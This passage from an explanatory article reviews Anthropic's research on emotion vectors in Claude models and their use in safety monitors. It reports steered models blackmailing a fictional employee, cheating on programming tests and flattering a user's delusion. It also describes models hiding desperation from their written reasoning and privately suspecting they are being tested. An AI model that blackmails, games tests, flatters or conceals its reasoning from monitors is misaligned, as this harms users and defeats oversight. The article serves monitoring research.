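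| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Over seven programming tasks and a wider range of steering strengths, cheating rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. The pattern was fairly consistent across the tasks. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the increase with "desperate" isn't simply what any steering would cause, or an effect of unpleasant emotions in general.

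The blackmail results come from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The released version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it never blackmailed anyone. The steering results therefore show how desperation can affect behaviour in a related model, but they don't measure how often the released version would blackmail.

Other vectors had less orderly effects. Slight steering towards "angry" made blackmail more common, but stronger steering made it less common because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage over Kyle. Strong steering away from "calm" also often led the model to expose the affair. Counting only blackmail would make these runs look like improvements. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail too, and the model reasoned confidently, with few moral reservations. A monitor might therefore need to watch for unusually low readings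 of some emotions as well as high readings of others.

Steering with an emotion vector can also reduce one problem while making another worse. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating, but steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more sycophantic. Steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely disagreed, but with strong steering towards "loving" it called the paintings a gift.

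The transcripts of cheating give the clearest case for reading the model's internal activity instead of its text. When the researchers steered away from "calm", the model's reasoning was visibly agitated, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they steered towards "desperate", it cheated just as often on the list task, but its reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so a person who checked only the text for emotional language would have missed it. In Anthropic's summary of the work, Sofroniew and colleagues also warn that training models not to express emotions may leave the emotion representations in place and teach the models to mask them.

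### One moment at a time

The vectors track what the researchers call the operative emotion, the one that matters for the text the model is processing or about to write, rather than a lasting state of the assistant. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" reading first rose sharply in response to Kyle's desperation, when the model read his email begging a colleague to keep the affair secret. The reading was high again later, when the model, writing as Alex, noted that only seven minutes were left and decided on blackmail. A monitor that averaged over the whole transcript would mix these two readings.

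Reading only the assistant's own turns solves part of this problem. To find the best place to read, the researchers used eight messages where they expected the reply's emotion to differ from the user's. In one, a user cheerfully reported putting all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, had a correlation of 0.87 with the average reading over the reply's first 20 tokens. For readings at the end of the user's message, the correlation was 0.59.

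The reading at the colon accounts for about 76 per cent of the variance in the reply's readings, and the reading on the user's message for about 35 per cent. A monitor could therefore get some warning before the model writes anything. But eight prompts is a small sample, and some of the correlation may come from habits common to most replies, since the "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight. The result also concerns only the emotional tone of the opening words. It doesn't show that the reading at the colon would reveal a decision to cheat that the model reaches after several failed attempts. In the list task, the "desperate" reading rose only as those attempts failed.

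Even in the assistant's turns, a reading may reflect someone else's emotion, because the vectors temporarily track the emotions of characters when Claude writes a story. To separate speakers, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a human and an assistant had different, randomly chosen emotions, and computed new vectors for each combination of speaker and turn. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, nearly perpendicular to it, for the other person's emotion. Both sets worked much the same way for the human and the assistant, and for two characters called Person 1 and Person 2.

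The model thus distinguishes "this speaker" from "the other speaker". The researchers found no direction reserved for the assistant, but they can't rule one out. A monitor could tell a desperate user from a desperate assistant in an ordinary chat by combining the "this speaker" directions with the transcript's record of who is speaking. It would still fail when the assistant speaks as a character.

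Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to find a lasting emotional state directly, by training a classifier for hidden emotions on dialogues from five kinds of situation. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues ranged from 39 per cent, when a character had an emotion but talked about a neutral topic, to 83 per cent, when the character discussed other people. The classifier failed on natural documents, but the held-out dialogues could not reveal this because they came from the same prompts as the training dialogues.

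The researchers suggest that a lasting state, if there is one, may take a form that can't be read with a weighted sum. Alternatively, the model may leave the information at earlier points in the text and retrieve it through attention when it becomes relevant. They saw something like this retrieval in sentences about two people with different emotions. When the text referred back to one of them, as "her" for example, that person's emotion reappeared in the later layers. If the assistant's state works the same way, reading a neuron or a dictionary feature between retrievals wouldn't detect it either.

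### From a causal vector to an alarm

Sofroniew and colleagues propose that a spike in "desperate" or "panicked" readings, during training or after release, could prompt closer scrutiny of the model's output. They argue that this might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can precede many kinds of misconduct. This is plausible, since the same vector influenced both blackmail and cheating. But useful monitoring also requires a low rate of false positives, which steering experiments don't measure.

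The closest thing to a test of prediction used six versions of the blackmail scenario, with 50 runs of each. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings, both before and during the reply. But the text before the reply is identical in all 50 runs of a version, so each vector has only six distinct readings at that point. These readings can indicate that a situation is risky, but not which of the 50 runs will end in blackmail. All six versions also gave the model an incentive to misbehave, so the test did not measure how often the readings would be high in ordinary work.

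In other transcripts, the readings rose during ordinary tasks. The "desperate" reading rose in a routine programming session when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget and needed to be efficient. The "panicked" reading rose when a document listed 20 customers and the model counted 21. The researchers also looked for the strongest activations of some of the vectors in transcripts from reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards the model for completing tasks. Most came from writing whose emotional tone was part of the task, such as role-play, or from emotional material in the prompt, so a reviewer who checked the strongest activations would spend much of the time reading fiction.

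Further training would also shift the readings. The researchers compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base version, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Just before a reply, Sonnet 4.5 had higher readings for subdued emotions such as "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective", and lower ones for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The shifts were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (correlation 0.90). A threshold chosen on the base model could therefore give too many alarms for gloom in Sonnet 4.5, even on neutral questions. The comparison used the same vectors for both versions and assumed that the vectors had kept their meaning.

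### Are human emotion words the right labels?

All 171 vectors have human emotion names because the researchers started from a list of emotion words. The procedure would return a vector for every word on the list, even if another description fit the activity better. For example, the "surprised" vector activated when a user mentioned an attached contract but no document was there, so it could equally be a signal that something doesn't match. The "hysterical" vector activated when the model kept recounting the same words and announcing a final answer, which could be described as "repeated checking" without implying any emotion.

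The names can also lead people to expect too much. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that attributing human emotions to a chatbot can encourage misplaced trust or attachment. *Functional Emotion Without Character* describes their findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions. This distinction usefully limits what a label such as "desperate" should mean.

Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the word refers to a specific, measurable pattern of activity with known effects on behaviour. The model learned from human writing and plays a character modelled on people, so human psychology is a sensible source of descriptions of what that character will do. They think that refusing to use this vocabulary would make people miss important behaviour. Human emotions also provide a baseline for noticing where a model differs.

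The reply is convincing to the extent that the ordinary meaning of a word predicts something new. Here it did so fairly well. One would expect a desperate person to cut corners, a calm one to have fewer scruples, and a furious one to spoil their own plan, and the steered model did all three. But a less human label might predict the same behavior. The researchers describe the "desperate" vector as tracking the assistant's reaction to "goal-directed pressure". To decide between the two labels, one could have people use each description to predict the vector's readings on new transcripts, then compare their accuracy. A transcript about a lonely person pleading for company would be a good test, since it contains desperation but no task to finish.

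The objection also applies to dictionary features. An SAE learns its features without emotion labels, but someone then has to describe them, and the most natural description of Claude 3 Sonnet's sadness feature is still a human word. For monitoring, it matters more that the reviewer knows what activates the unit. A label such as "desperate, including when the model is short of space to finish a task" is clumsy, but it would keep the reviewer from mistaking a long programming session for a crisis.

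### Monitors that translate activity into words

Anthropic has since developed a tool that doesn't require a list of emotions or a fixed dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first describes, in ordinary language, the activity at one point in the text, and the second tries to rebuild that activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. An SAE also rebuilds the activity, but it uses a few active features, each of which then needs a description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the readable output as the main advantage over such earlier tools.

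A person or another model could monitor for desperation by searching these descriptions for signs of it. They would read a sentence about the situation instead of a number, which might make it easier to tell a desperate user from a desperate character in a novel. The descriptions could also mention states that nobody had listed in advance.

Nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main examples with other methods. However, a description could leave out an emotion that contributes little to the reconstruction, much as a dictionary can lack a feature for a rare concept. Because the two models are trained together, they could also in principle come to use some words in a sense that a human reader wouldn't guess.

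Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The most notable finding concerned suspicion of being tested rather than emotion. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026), Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail Kyle in a version of the same scenario and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that it might be a test. But the descriptions of its activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated such suspicion in more than 5 per cent of cases. In most of those evaluations, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it.

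Companies would have to calibrate emotion monitors on tests like these. If a model treats the threat to replace it as staged, a low "desperate" reading is poor evidence of what the reading would be when the threat seems real. Researchers would need to check the transcripts for unspoken suspicion before using them to set a threshold.

Anthropic's interpretability team now gives such practical uses priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, which motivated much of its work on dictionary features. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious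 reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

One reason for the change at Anthropic is that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect a model's activity directly. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.
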